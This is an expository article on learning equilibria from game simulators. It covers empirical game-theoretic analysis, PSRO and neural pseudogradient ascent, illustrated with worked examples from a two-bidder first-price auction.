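# Learning equilibrium play directly from simulations with neural networks

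## Games that can be simulated but not written down

Game theory studies situations in which several participants each choose what to do, and what each one earns depends on everyone's choices. In an auction, for example, a bidder wants to offer enough to win without overpaying, and how much that is depends on her rivals' offers. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per participant, where no one can gain by changing only her own. Economists use equilibria to predict how a market will behave, and governments and companies rely on those predictions when they choose rules for selling radio spectrum or advertising space.

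A person can derive the equilibrium of a textbook game with pen and paper, but nobody knows how to do this for most auctions with several items. Many of these auctions can still be simulated by a program that takes strategies as input and returns payoffs, and researchers have used such programs to find approximate equilibria for a little over twenty years. Some newer methods train neural networks on the simulated outcomes until the networks play an equilibrium or something close to one.

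### Strategies, payoffs and regret

In a game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. A payoff function gives what each player receives under each combination of strategies. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025), a survey of simulation-based methods, uses uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff from strategy sᵢ when the others play s₋ᵢ.

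Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy, σᵢ, gives each of a player's strategies a probability, and her payoff becomes an average over the random draws. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses every round once her opponent notices, but she breaks even on average against any opponent if she picks among the three options at random with equal probability.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most while the others' strategies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium every player is best-responding to all the others at once. Regret measures how far a set of strategies σ falls short of that:

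regretᵢ(σ) = ( max over s′ of uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

The first term is the most that player i could earn by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, and the second is what she earns now. The regret of the whole set is the largest regret of any player. It is zero if and only if the set is a Nash equilibrium. Numerical methods rarely reach exactly zero, so most results concern an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching.

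Some papers call the same quantity utility loss or exploitability. "Regret" also has a second meaning, in research on no-regret learning. *Learning Continuous and Pure Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Heidekrüger, 2024) defines this second kind of regret as what a player lost over a series of rounds by not playing the single best action throughout.

### Private information

Bidders rarely know how much an item is worth to one another. John Harsanyi's Bayesian games, from the 1960s, model this by giving each player a type, which is private information such as her value for the item. Each type is drawn at random from a distribution that all the players know. A strategy specifies what a player does for every type she might have. In an auction, it is a bid function, a rule that turns values into bids. In an example Parkes gives in *Playing with symmetry with neural networks*, such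 a rule might have a bidder who values the item at $1 million bid $900,000. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these type-dependent strategies.

A player's payoff in a Bayesian game can be measured at three stages. Ex ante, before chance has drawn any types, her expected payoff averages over all possible outcomes. At the interim stage, she knows her own type and averages only over her rivals' types. Ex post, after the bids are in, her payoff is the amount she actually earned.

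### A first-price auction with two bidders

Two bidders compete for one item. Each bidder's value for the item is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. A winner with value v and bid b earns v − b, and the loser earns nothing. Bidding one's full value therefore earns nothing, win or lose, so each bidder must decide how far below her value to bid.

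Suppose the rival bids some fixed fraction c of her value, with c at least 1/2. A bid of b, no higher than c, wins when the rival's value is below b/c, which happens with probability b/c. The interim expected payoff is

(v − b) × b/c

Its derivative with respect to b is (v − 2b)/c, which is zero at b = v/2. This doesn't depend on c, so bidding half one's value is the best response to any rival of this sort. Among proportional rules, the two bidders are best-responding to each other only if both bid v/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, prove that this is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium and extend it to n bidders, each of whom bids (n − 1)/n of her value. They also point out that the argument only verifies a candidate somebody has already guessed and doesn't show how to find one.

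In equilibrium, a bidder with value v wins with probability v and gains v/2 from winning, so the bidder's expected payoff is v²/2. The average over all values is 1/6.

If both bidders instead bid two thirds of their values, the higher value still wins, so a bidder with value v wins with probability v but keeps only v/3. Her interim payoff is v²/3 and her ex ante payoff is 1/9. If she alone switched to bidding v/2, she would win whenever the rival's value was below 3v/4 and keep v/2, for an interim payoff of 3v²/8, or 1/8 on average. Her regret is therefore 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72, which is small in absolute terms but an eighth of what she currently earns.

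The gain from switching also depends on whether it is measured before or after the bidder learns her value. For a bidder who already knows her value v, the gain is v²/24, which rises from 0 at v = 0 to 1/24 at v = 1, three times the ex ante figure. Heidekrüger describes the ex ante ε as an average-case measure and the interim ε as a worst-case one. A small ex ante ε does not guarantee a small interim ε.

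The neat answer also depends on values being spread evenly over a range. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (Heymann and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives the solution when each value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. No fixed bid is an equilibrium for bidders of value 1. If they always bid 0.3, for example, either of them would do better with 0.31. In equilibrium a bidder of value 1 randomises, bidding at most b with probability 1/(1 − b) − 1, for b up to 1/2. A bid of b then wins with probability 1/(2(1 − b)), so every bid in that range gives her the same expected payoff, 1/2.

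### What a simulator returns

Everything above used the payoff function, which the analyst does not have in a simulation-based game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, set out the usual terms. The analyst knows the players and their strategies, and can query a black-box program for noisy samples of the payoffs under any combination of strategies. The true payoff is the average those samples approach as the number of runs grows. Researchers have studied supply chains, advertising auctions, energy markets and network routing in this way. Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti (2019), in *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games*, add military engagements and stress that each query may take a lot of time or computation.

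A simulator for the two-bidder auction would draw two values, apply the two bid functions and return each player's payoff. With values of 0.9 and 0.6 and both players bidding two thirds of their value, the bids are 0.6 and 0.4 and the payoffs are 0.3 and 0. Over many runs, a player's average payoff approaches the expected 1/9, but single payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.124, so it takes 8,000 runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the 1/72 regret. That average measures only what the current strategies earn. Regret also requires the payoff of the best deviation, which the analyst has to search for because no query returns it.

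The simulator also does not supply the usable derivatives that neural networks normally learn from. In the earlier run with values 0.9 and 0.6, suppose the first bidder's bid varies while the rival's stays at 0.4. Below 0.4 she earns nothing. Just above 0.4 her payoff jumps to 0.5, then falls by one cent for every cent she adds. The slope is therefore 0 in a run she loses and −1 in a run she wins. Bidding more helps her only by occasionally winning her an extra auction, and that gain comes entirely at the jump, where the payoff has no slope.

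Averaging over more runs does not fix this. Against a rival who bids half her value, the expected payoff of a bid b (up to 1/2) is 2b(v − b). Its true slope is 2v − 4b, which is positive for bids below v/2 and negative for bids above it. The average of the slopes from individual runs is −2b, which is negative at every positive bid. A network that followed this average would keep cutting its bids, and Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that standard gradient computation would end with all bidders bidding zero. Their method, neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), instead estimates the slope from randomly perturbed strategies.

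### Where the formulas run out

In a single-item auction where bidders draw their values independently from one common distribution and can bid any amount, each should bid what she expects the highest rival value to be, given that it is below her own. In the two-bidder example, that is v/2. But real bids come in increments, and Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* that with discrete bids there is in general no formula for the equilibrium, even for identical bidders. The classic proofs show that an equilibrium exists but not how to compute it. The paper gives the first efficient algorithm for that case.

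When bidders differ, the usual approach turns the best-response conditions into a system of differential equations. Heymann and Mertikopoulos count numerical instability among this approach's main difficulties. These methods also require bidders' values to be independent, which is unrealistic in online advertising, where one user's visit may be valuable to many advertisers at once.

*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when bidders' values are not independent, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary payoff table, a problem for which nobody has a fast general algorithm. The result holds even with only three permitted bids. For independent values that follow different distributions, the problem's difficulty is still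 unknown.

There are few theoretical results for auctions of several items. Bichler and colleagues report that no explicit equilibrium is known for first-price auctions of several identical goods or for combinatorial ones, in which bidders make offers on packages. Parkes describes a small spectrum sale in which two regional companies each want one licence and a national company wants both. Each regional company would like the other to pay most of the cost of outbidding the national one. In 2021 Parkes said this three-bidder model was at the frontier of what analytical methods could handle.

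Hardness results concern the worst case, but particular auctions may be much easier to solve. Heymann and Mertikopoulos tried fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the others' past behaviour. On a two-bidder auction with correlated values, it came within 0.000012 of equilibrium, and its final errors were also small on 20 random instances. However, they could compute every best response from the full distribution of values, which someone with only a simulator doesn't have.

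### Estimating payoffs or training strategies

One approach is empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), in which the analyst runs the simulator on many combinations of strategies, estimates the missing payoff model from the results, and solves that model with the ordinary tools of game theory. For the two-bidder auction, she might list a few rules, such as bidding half or two thirds of one's value, average the payoffs for each pairing, and solve the resulting table. She can then reuse the model for other questions. But the model usually covers only the strategies on her list, so she will not find v/2 unless she listed it.

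The alternative, direct equilibrium learning, skips the model. The analyst represents each bid function as a neural network, lets the networks play against each other in the simulator, and adjusts them towards higher payoffs until no player gains by deviating. This produces only a set of strategies.

Wellman and colleagues treat this second route as separate from their subject. Their sixty-page survey mentions it in one sentence, on work that uses deep networks to learn equilibrium behaviour or optimal mechanisms (the rules of an auction or contest) without constructing a game model. They cite Bichler and colleagues, Marchesi and colleagues, Dütting and colleagues, and Gatti and Restelli's *Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation–Based Extensive–Form Games* (2011).

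Two of the four papers are poor examples of working without a payoff model. Marchesi and colleagues model the unknown payoff function as a draw from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve, and update their estimate of it after every query. They describe Gatti and Restelli as extending to sequential games an older method that first fits the payoff functions and then solves the fitted game. Bichler and colleagues and Dütting and colleagues clearly work without a payoff model.

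Among current methods that model payoffs, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) alternate between solving a payoff table and training new strategies against the solution. NPGA trains bid functions directly. Equilibrium solver networks are trained once on many games and then output an approximate equilibrium for any payoff table they are given. RegretNet, by Dütting and colleagues, learns auction rules instead of bidding strategies, so that bidding one's true value is close to a best response.

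Four questions about these methods are in dispute. The first is whether training settles on an equilibrium at all. The two-bidder auction is an easy test because v/2 is the best response to so many different rivals, but in other games learners can keep adjusting to each other without settling. The second is how to check a result when there is no formula to compare it with and the best deviation is also unknown. The third is how many simulator runs training needs, since every estimate of a payoff or a slope uses some. The fourth is whether a learned strategy is useful in a game it was not trained on. With three bidders, for example, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. If both bidders in the two-bidder auction did the same, each would earn 1/72 less on average than by switching alone to v/2.

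## Estimating payoffs first and solving the resulting game

Wellman and colleagues value empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) mainly because the simulated world can be far more complicated than the game the analyst has to solve. A simulated market may include shifting demand, hidden information and many kinds of trader, but if each trader chooses among three strategies, the analyst only has to solve a three-strategy game.

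The earliest example they found is William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction. Many later studies drew on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments between trading programs entered by research teams. Analysts could use these programs as the strategies in their games, and one study helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

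### A payoff table for the two-bidder auction

Suppose the analyst's list for the two-bidder auction has three rules: bidding 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 of one's value v. Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007), in *Learning payoff functions in infinite games*, give an exact formula for the average payoff in each pairing, so we can see what the table would look like without sampling error:

| Bidder's own rule | Rival bids 0.4v | Rival bids 0.6v | Rival bids 0.8v |
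|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4v | 0.2000 | 0.1333 | 0.1000 |
| 0.6v | 0.1704 | 0.1333 | 0.1000 |
| 0.8v | 0.0917 | 0.0813 | 0.0667 |

Against a rival who bids 0.4v, the best of the three rules is also 0.4v, so both bidding 0.4v is an equilibrium of the table, and each bidder earns 0.2. Both bidding 0.6v is also an equilibrium, but a bidder who switched to 0.4v would earn exactly the same. If these two payoffs were estimated from simulations, a tiny error in either could make the second equilibrium disappear.

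Most tables are too large to solve by eye. A common method is replicator dynamics, which starts from a mixed strategy σ and repeatedly raises the probability of strategies that earn more than average:

new σ(s) = σ(s) × [1 + α(U(s) − Ū)]

Here U(s), the deviation payoff of strategy s, is what a player earns with s while everyone else plays σ. Ū is the average of these payoffs under σ, and α sets the step size. If the analyst starts with equal probabilities in the auction, the deviation payoffs are 0.144, 0.135 and 0.080, so the next mixture puts the most weight on 0.4v. Repeating the step leads to a mixture that plays only 0.4v. In other games the procedure can cycle, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

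In the full auction, however, it is not an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0.4v. A rival who follows that rule never bids more than 0.4, so the best reply is to bid v/2 or 0.4, whichever is smaller. If a bidder who switches to this reply has a value below 0.8, she wins with probability v/0.8 and keeps v/2. With a higher value, she wins for certain and keeps v − 0.4. These two cases add 0.1067 and 0.1 to her average payoff, about 0.2067 in total. Her regret from staying with 0.4v is therefore 1/150, or about 0.0067. More simulation runs would not expose this regret, because the better rule isn't on the list.

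Adding the true equilibrium rule, v/2, doesn't solve the problem either. Against 0.4v it earns only 0.1967, because a bidder with a high value offers more than the 0.4 she needs to win. The larger table has a new equilibrium at v/2, but it is still an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0.4v. The analyst cannot tell from the table which equilibrium would survive in the full game.

An equilibrium of the table means only that no player gains by switching to another strategy on the list. Wellman and colleagues call the game in the table a restricted game and acknowledge that little theory connects its equilibria to those of the full game. This matters less when the list covers the strategies people actually use. If every trader in a market uses one of five known programs, the restricted game may be the one the analyst cares about.

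### Filling in only part of the table

The table also grows quickly. With n players and |S| strategies each, there are |S|ⁿ combinations of strategies, or profiles. If the players are interchangeable, all that matters is how many of them choose each strategy, and the number of distinct profiles falls to

C(n + |S| − 1, n)

In a symmetric game, two bidders with three rules have 6 distinct profiles. Five players with three strategies have 21 instead of 243. But five players with 21 strategies have 53,130, and 100 players with five strategies have 4,598,126.

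The analyst can leave most of these cells empty. To test whether a pure profile is an equilibrium of the restricted game, she needs only its payoffs and those of every profile that one player can reach by switching strategies. If there are five strategies and 100 interchangeable players all use the same one, the test requires only five profiles. Testing a mixed equilibrium requires more, because she must simulate every combination of the strategies in the mixture and the deviations from each.

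Finding a good candidate is harder than testing one. One search method repeatedly takes the profile with the lowest regret so far and simulates one of its untested deviations. Wellman and colleagues report that it typically confirms a low-regret profile after exploring a small fraction of the table. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, they also describe a procedure that needs only 2|S| − 1 profiles, but it guarantees only that regret is at most 0.5. Finding an exact equilibrium can require simulating the whole table.

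Another shortcut is to solve a game with fewer players. In deviation-preserving reduction, each player in the small game represents one player in the large game, but treats each opponent as a block of players who all act alike. Erik Brinkman's 2018 thesis used four or six players to approximate financial markets with up to 216 traders. This introduced little regret compared with the variability of the market models, although such an approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

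### Predicting payoffs by regression

The analyst can also predict the missing payoffs from the ones she has. Vorobeychik and colleagues were among the first to do this. They describe each strategy by a number between 0 and 1, such as a bidder's bid factor, and fit a function that takes a player's own number and a summary of the others' numbers and returns an expected payoff. Their simplest useful form, for a bidder with factor s and a rival with factor t, is

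û(s, t) = a₂s² + a₁s + b₂t² + b₁t + d

No term contains both s and t, so the best choice against every rival is s = −a₁/(2a₂), provided a₂ is negative. A least-squares fit to the nine payoffs in the auction table, which requires no further simulation, gives s of about 0.456. This is closer to the correct 0.5 than any factor on the analyst's list. If both bidders use it, their regret in the full auction is about 0.0013, roughly a fifth of the regret at 0.4v.

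This auction suits the method unusually well because v/2 is the best reply to any rival who bids at least half her value. When Vorobeychik and colleagues tested the method on randomly drawn bid factors, quadratic functions gave lower average regret than the raw table for every training set of fewer than 20 factors. Cubic and quartic functions did worse because they overfitted. When the payoff samples were very noisy, every method did badly.

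The second test was a game with no known solution, in which five players bid for time slots to complete a job. A single number controlled how much each player counted the price of a slot she was already winning when choosing her next bid. The full data set covered all 53,130 profiles for 21 values of this number. The regression used only the 126 profiles built from five of those values and gave an equilibrium at 0.876, with a regret of 0.0027. Solving the five-value table directly gave a mixture of 0.85 and 0.9 with a regret of 0.0238, almost nine times as large. Both regrets count only deviations to the 21 simulated values, so a more sophisticated kind of bidding strategy might gain more.

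### Training a network on deviation payoffs

Regression of this kind needs strategies that lie on a scale. A bid factor of 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but five tournament programs written by different teams have no such order. Even a perfect payoff function may be slow to use. With 100 players and five strategies, computing one deviation payoff exactly means averaging over about 4.4 million combinations of opponents' strategies.

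Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, train a neural network to predict deviation payoffs directly. The network takes a mixed strategy as a list of probabilities and predicts what a player would earn with each pure strategy if everyone else played the mixture. Replicator dynamics needs only these predictions. The network is still a payoff model, since it predicts earnings and a separate solver chooses the strategy.

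To produce a training example, the program draws a mixture at random, samples a pure strategy for each player from it, and runs the simulator once. A single run gives a very noisy estimate of the deviation payoffs, which are averages over millions of strategy combinations. But nearby mixtures have similar deviation payoffs, so the network can average out much of the noise by fitting many runs at once.

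The predictions need to be accurate mainly near an equilibrium, so the program runs half of its simulations there. After a first round of training on mixtures from the whole range, it solves for candidate equilibria. It then draws new mixtures near each one, simulates them, retrains the network on all the data and solves again. Sokota and colleagues repeated this ten times in their experiments.

They used artificial games whose true payoffs they could compute, which let them measure regret exactly. In games with 100 players and five strategies, they allowed at most 5,000 simulator queries, or about one for every 900 profiles. On congestion games, where players share facilities that become less attractive as more people use them, the network did about as well as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On two harder classes of game, it found mixtures with much lower regret. With added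 noise half as large as the spread of the payoffs, the network's results were comparable to those of the earlier method without noise.

The approach scaled to 10,000 players, but it depends on many of them being interchangeable. It finds only equilibria in which all players of the same kind use the same mixture, and preliminary tests suggested that accuracy falls much faster when there are about as many strategies as players. It occasionally returned a mixture with high regret, so Sokota and colleagues suggest simulating each final candidate again. They found that this required many samples and used 1,000 per candidate. The resulting regret estimates were accurate in the congestion games but often too high in the harder games.

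Researchers can use a function of bid factors to find a good factor they did not list, or a network to find a good mixture they did not simulate. They would not have found the rule of bidding v/2 but never more than 0.4 with either method, because it is neither a bid factor nor a mixture of listed rules.

### Adding strategies with PSRO

PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for such strategies automatically. It repeats four steps:

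1. Simulate the current strategies against each other and fill in the payoff table.
2. Solve the table, which gives a mixture for each player.
3. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the table and start again.

If step 2 computes a Nash equilibrium and step 3 finds an exact best response, the procedure is the double oracle method from 2003. It can stop when the best responses are already in the table, because then no player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, notes that the method must eventually reach this point if the game has finitely many strategies. But in the worst case the table has to include all of them, and in some sequential games the number of rounds grows exponentially.

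Regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategies, can rise as strategies are added to the table. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two players and four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the table contains only strategy 1, both players use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. After strategy 2 is added, both players use it, and the possible gain from switching to strategy 4 rises to 4. After strategy 3 is added, the possible gain rises to 5. Regret falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

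An exact best-response method would avoid this sequence, since the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4. But best responses can also raise regret, as the two-bidder auction shows. The best response to the table's equilibrium bid of 0.4v is to bid v/2 or 0.4, whichever is smaller. When this capped rule is added to the table, it does better than the other three rules against every opponent, so both bidders now use it. Each earns 0.1753 if a coin toss settles ties. But a bidder can beat a rival who never bids above 0.4 by bidding slightly more than that. If she does this whenever her value exceeds about 0.55 and otherwise bids v/2, she earns almost 0.1965, so regret has risen from 0.0067 to about 0.021.

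The old profile, which had lower regret, is still in the table. Regret rose because the procedure moved to the table's new equilibrium instead of keeping the profile with the least regret in the full game. Always choosing the least-regret profile would prevent such increases, but the analyst would have to know the full-game regret of every candidate. Wellman and colleagues add that training against that profile does not always produce the most useful new strategies.

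Training against the table's equilibrium can also produce a strategy that does well against that mixture but poorly against everything else. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a solver that gives every strategy in the table a minimum probability, so the learner keeps facing varied opponents. In one simple auction game, another group found that even adding random strategies could speed up the search substantially. There is still no general rule for which mixture to train against.

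At the other extreme, the learner can train only against the most recent strategy, which in a symmetric game amounts to self-play. Step 2 then doesn't need the payoff table. PSRO keeps the table so that earlier strategies remain available as opponents, and methods inspired by it have performed very well in large games, including StarCraft and a version of the board game Stratego. The best responses in games of that size are only approximate, and *Policy Space Response Oracles* points out that failing to find a better response therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

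### How accurate the payoffs need to be

One argument for payoff models is that the effect of sampling error can be bounded. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues prove that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, then any equilibrium of the estimated table has a regret of at most 2ε in the true restricted game. In the estimated table, no deviation earns more than the equilibrium strategy. A deviation's true payoff is at most ε above its estimate, and the equilibrium strategy's true payoff is at most ε below its estimate, so the true gain from deviating is at most 2ε. The same bound holds for mixed strategies, since averaging payoffs cannot increase the largest error.

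Conversely, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated table. A list of all profiles with an estimated regret of at most 2ε therefore includes every equilibrium of the restricted game. Some profiles on the list will not be equilibria, but none can have a true regret above 4ε.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of simulation runs per profile:

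m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of payoffs in a single run, K is the number of payoffs to estimate, and δ is the acceptable probability that any estimate is off by more than ε. In the three-rule auction, c is 0.6 and K is 9. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.005 with 95% confidence, ε must be 0.0025, which takes about 170,000 runs for each pairing. The guarantee covers only deviations to the three listed rules, so it doesn't cover the 0.0067 that a bidder can gain with the capped rule.

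*Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) reduces the number of runs in two ways. It uses a bound that tightens when payoffs vary little from run to run, and it stops simulating strategies that are clearly worse than some alternative. In random two-player games with 30 strategies per player, sampling every profile equally took 28.4 million samples to reach a fixed accuracy. Dropping poor strategies along the way cut this to 16.7 million, even with the Hoeffding bound, which does not tighten when variance is low. With only five strategies per player, there were few to drop, and the extra rounds of sampling raised the total from 540,000 to 830,000.

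Such guarantees tend to be very cautious. In a small auction example from Wellman and colleagues, with 20 runs per profile, the theory guaranteed only that the estimated payoffs were within 5.63 of their true values, although every payoff in the table was below 6. The equilibrium they computed from those runs had a regret of 0.01. They also estimated its regret by bootstrapping, which means rebuilding the table many times from random redraws of the recorded payoffs. In 95 per cent of the rebuilt tables, the regret was at most about 0.72. This figure is more useful than 5.63, but it is not guaranteed, and it can be too low when rare outcomes are missing from the data.

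Analysts can also correct payoffs for luck. In one supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition, each run took seven processor-hours, and payoffs depended heavily on how much customers happened to buy. Researchers estimated the effect of demand and adjusted for it, which cut the simulation they needed by up to half.

### Using the same model for other questions

If the analyst adds a fourth rule to the three-rule auction, she needs to simulate only four new pairings and can reuse the results for the other six. She can also start the solver from different points to look for more equilibria. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues stress that some questions require finding every equilibrium. The price of anarchy, for instance, compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome the players could achieve together.

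The same data can help with choosing a game's rules. After the 2003 supply-chain tournament, organisers wanted to stop the competing programs from buying too many parts early. Researchers estimated a separate payoff table for each of several storage costs and solved each resulting game. Higher costs reduced the early buying, but no reasonable cost was enough to fix the problem. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) instead fits one model to a whole family of auctions.

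Answers to these further questions can be inaccurate even when regret is low. The simulator for the two-bidder auction could also record the seller's revenue, which averages 0.267 when both bidders bid 0.4v and 0.4 when both bid 0.6v. Both profiles are equilibria of the three-rule table, and neither has a regret above 0.0067 in the full auction. But the seller earns an average of 0.333 in the true equilibrium, so the first prediction is 20% too low and the second is 20% too high.

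## Training bidding strategies directly by self-play

Direct equilibrium learning searches over whole bid functions, so it needs no list of candidate rules. The best-known method, neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), dates from around 2020, but researchers were searching simulated games for equilibria well before that.

### Searches without neural networks

*Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games* (Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) presents an early method for games in which all players move at once. Players repeatedly look for a best response to the others' current strategies, using random search instead of an exact calculation.

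Gatti and Restelli extended the idea to games in which players take turns and each move is a number, such as a price. Their method uses no neural networks and does not fit payoff functions, although Marchesi and colleagues later described it as doing so. To score a possible first move, the program looks for the best reply by trying many, and scoring each reply may require trying many third moves. The program calls the simulator only when it reaches the end of the game. The search technique that did best, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of moves from a bell curve, refits the curve to the few moves that scored best, and draws again.

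Gatti and Restelli tested this on bargaining, where a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price until one accepts or time runs out. They looked for strategies that are optimal even in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. With a deadline of three rounds, the setting that needed the fewest simulator calls used about 33,000 and came within 0.078 of equilibrium. With six rounds, it used about 271 million. Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows poor play in those situations, took about 5,400 calls for six rounds and 1.9 million for twenty.

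The amount of computation grows so quickly because the search starts from scratch at every position. The program cannot use its results about replies to a price of 0.50 when it tries 0.51.

Marchesi and colleagues studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They looked for a maximin strategy, which earns the most against an opponent who sees it and then chooses the most harmful reply. In their example, an air-defence unit fires a missile at an aircraft, which can then release a flare to deflect it. They used the Gaussian process mentioned earlier, rather than a neural network, to estimate a range of plausible payoffs for every pair of strategies on a grid. The program keeps querying the best candidate and its closest challenger until the ranges show that the candidate is almost certainly better.

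On one set of smooth random games, the newer method's finished runs took about 2,000 queries on average, compared with about 23,800 for an earlier algorithm. The newer method also picked the right strategy more often, in 93% of runs instead of 85%. But an auction is not zero-sum among the bidders, because some of the money goes to the seller. A bid function also has to give a bid for every possible value, which is far too much to lay out on a grid.

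A neural network is a more practical way to store a bid function. It takes a value as input and outputs a bid, and changing one of its weights usually shifts the bids for many values. Training on a bidder with a value of 0.50 therefore also affects the network's bid at 0.51.

### Why ordinary gradients push bids to zero

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, computes the slope of the score with respect to each weight. In a first-price auction, as we saw earlier, the jump between losing and winning makes this slope misleading. We can easily calculate the size of the error for a network with a single weight θ that bids θv.

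Suppose both bidders in the two-bidder auction use the same θ. In one simulated auction, the winner earns (1 − θ)v, so the slope of her payoff with respect to θ is −v. The loser's slope is 0. A bidder with value v wins with probability v, which makes the average slope

−∫₀¹ v × v dv = −1/3

This is the same at every θ, however low the bids already are.

The true slope is different because a bidder who raises her θ alone also wins more auctions. If she uses a factor s while her rival uses θ, and s is no higher than θ, her expected payoff is s(1 − s)/(3θ). At s = θ the slope of this is

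(1 − 2θ)/(3θ) = −1/3 + (1 − θ)/(3θ)

The −1/3 term is the extra she pays in auctions she would have won anyway. The second term is the gain from additional wins, which backpropagation omits. At θ = 0.4 that gain is 0.5, so the true slope is about +0.17 and she should bid more. The two terms cancel at θ = 1/2, which is the equilibrium.

The figure of −1/3 is the slope of each bidder's average payoff when both bidders change θ together. The winner of each auction then stays the same, and each bidder earns (1 − θ)/3 on average. Backpropagation therefore pushes both bidders towards bidding zero, as a cartel would.

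Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) confirmed this by experiment in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*. When they trained networks on first-price auctions with the standard gradient, every run ended with all players bidding zero.

Ordinary gradients work in games where payoffs don't jump between losing and winning. *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (Hu, 2019) gives each player a network and repeatedly trains it to respond to the others' previous strategies, in games with as many as 24 players. The algorithm needs the formulas for the players' payoffs and for how the game evolves, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide, although Hu calls it model-free.

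### How NPGA estimates the slope

NPGA avoids the problem by changing the weights by small but noticeable amounts and measuring the change in average payoff. Suppose two bidders with θ = 0.4 have values of 0.50 and 0.55. They bid 0.20 and 0.22, so the first bidder loses. She would still lose if she increased her θ by a tiny amount, but if she raised it to 0.45, she would bid 0.225, win and earn 0.275.

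Bichler and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. For a single item, such a network has one input, one output and 141 adjustable numbers, which form the weight vector w. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of values for all the bidders, and simulate the auctions with everyone's current strategy. This gives each bidder's current average payoff.
2. For one bidder, make P copies of her network, and add random noise εₚ to the weights of copy p. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
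3. Let each copy play the same batch of auctions against the other bidders' current, unperturbed strategies. Its score φₚ is its average payoff minus the bidder's current average payoff.
4. Combine the scores into an estimate of the slope, g, and move the weights a small step in that direction.
5. Do the same for the other bidders, then start again with new values.

The estimate in step 4 is

g = (1/(σ²P)) × Σₚ φₚεₚ

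and the simplest update is w ← w + ηg, where η is the step size. In practice Bichler and colleagues use Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. A copy that earned more than the current network has a positive score, so its noise pulls the weights towards it. A copy that earned less pushes them away. All copies play the same auctions as the current network, so much of the luck in the draws cancels when the program subtracts one payoff from the other.

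With only θ to adjust, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose both bidders start at θ = 0.4 and we test perturbations of +0.05 and −0.05. A bidder's expected payoff is 0.2000 at 0.4, 0.2026 at 0.45 and 0.1896 at 0.35. The scores, which are the changes in payoff, are +0.0026 and −0.0104. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives a slope of about +0.13, which has the right sign but is lower than the true slope of +0.17.

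The gap arises because NPGA measures the slope of a slightly smoothed payoff. With perturbations of exactly ±0.05, the estimated slope reaches zero at θ ≈ 0.484 instead of 0.5. A bidder at that point could gain less than 0.0002 by deviating. Smaller perturbations would bring θ closer to 0.5, but they also produce smaller differences in payoff, which are harder to tell apart from noise.

The opponents keep their old weights in step 3 because giving both bidders the same perturbation would make the scores measure the cartel's payoff, (1 − θ)/3. Training would then drive the bids to zero again.

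With the standard settings of 64 perturbations and 131,072 auctions per batch, one training step for one bidder takes about 8.4 million simulated auctions. This is practical only because a graphics processor can run simple auctions in parallel.

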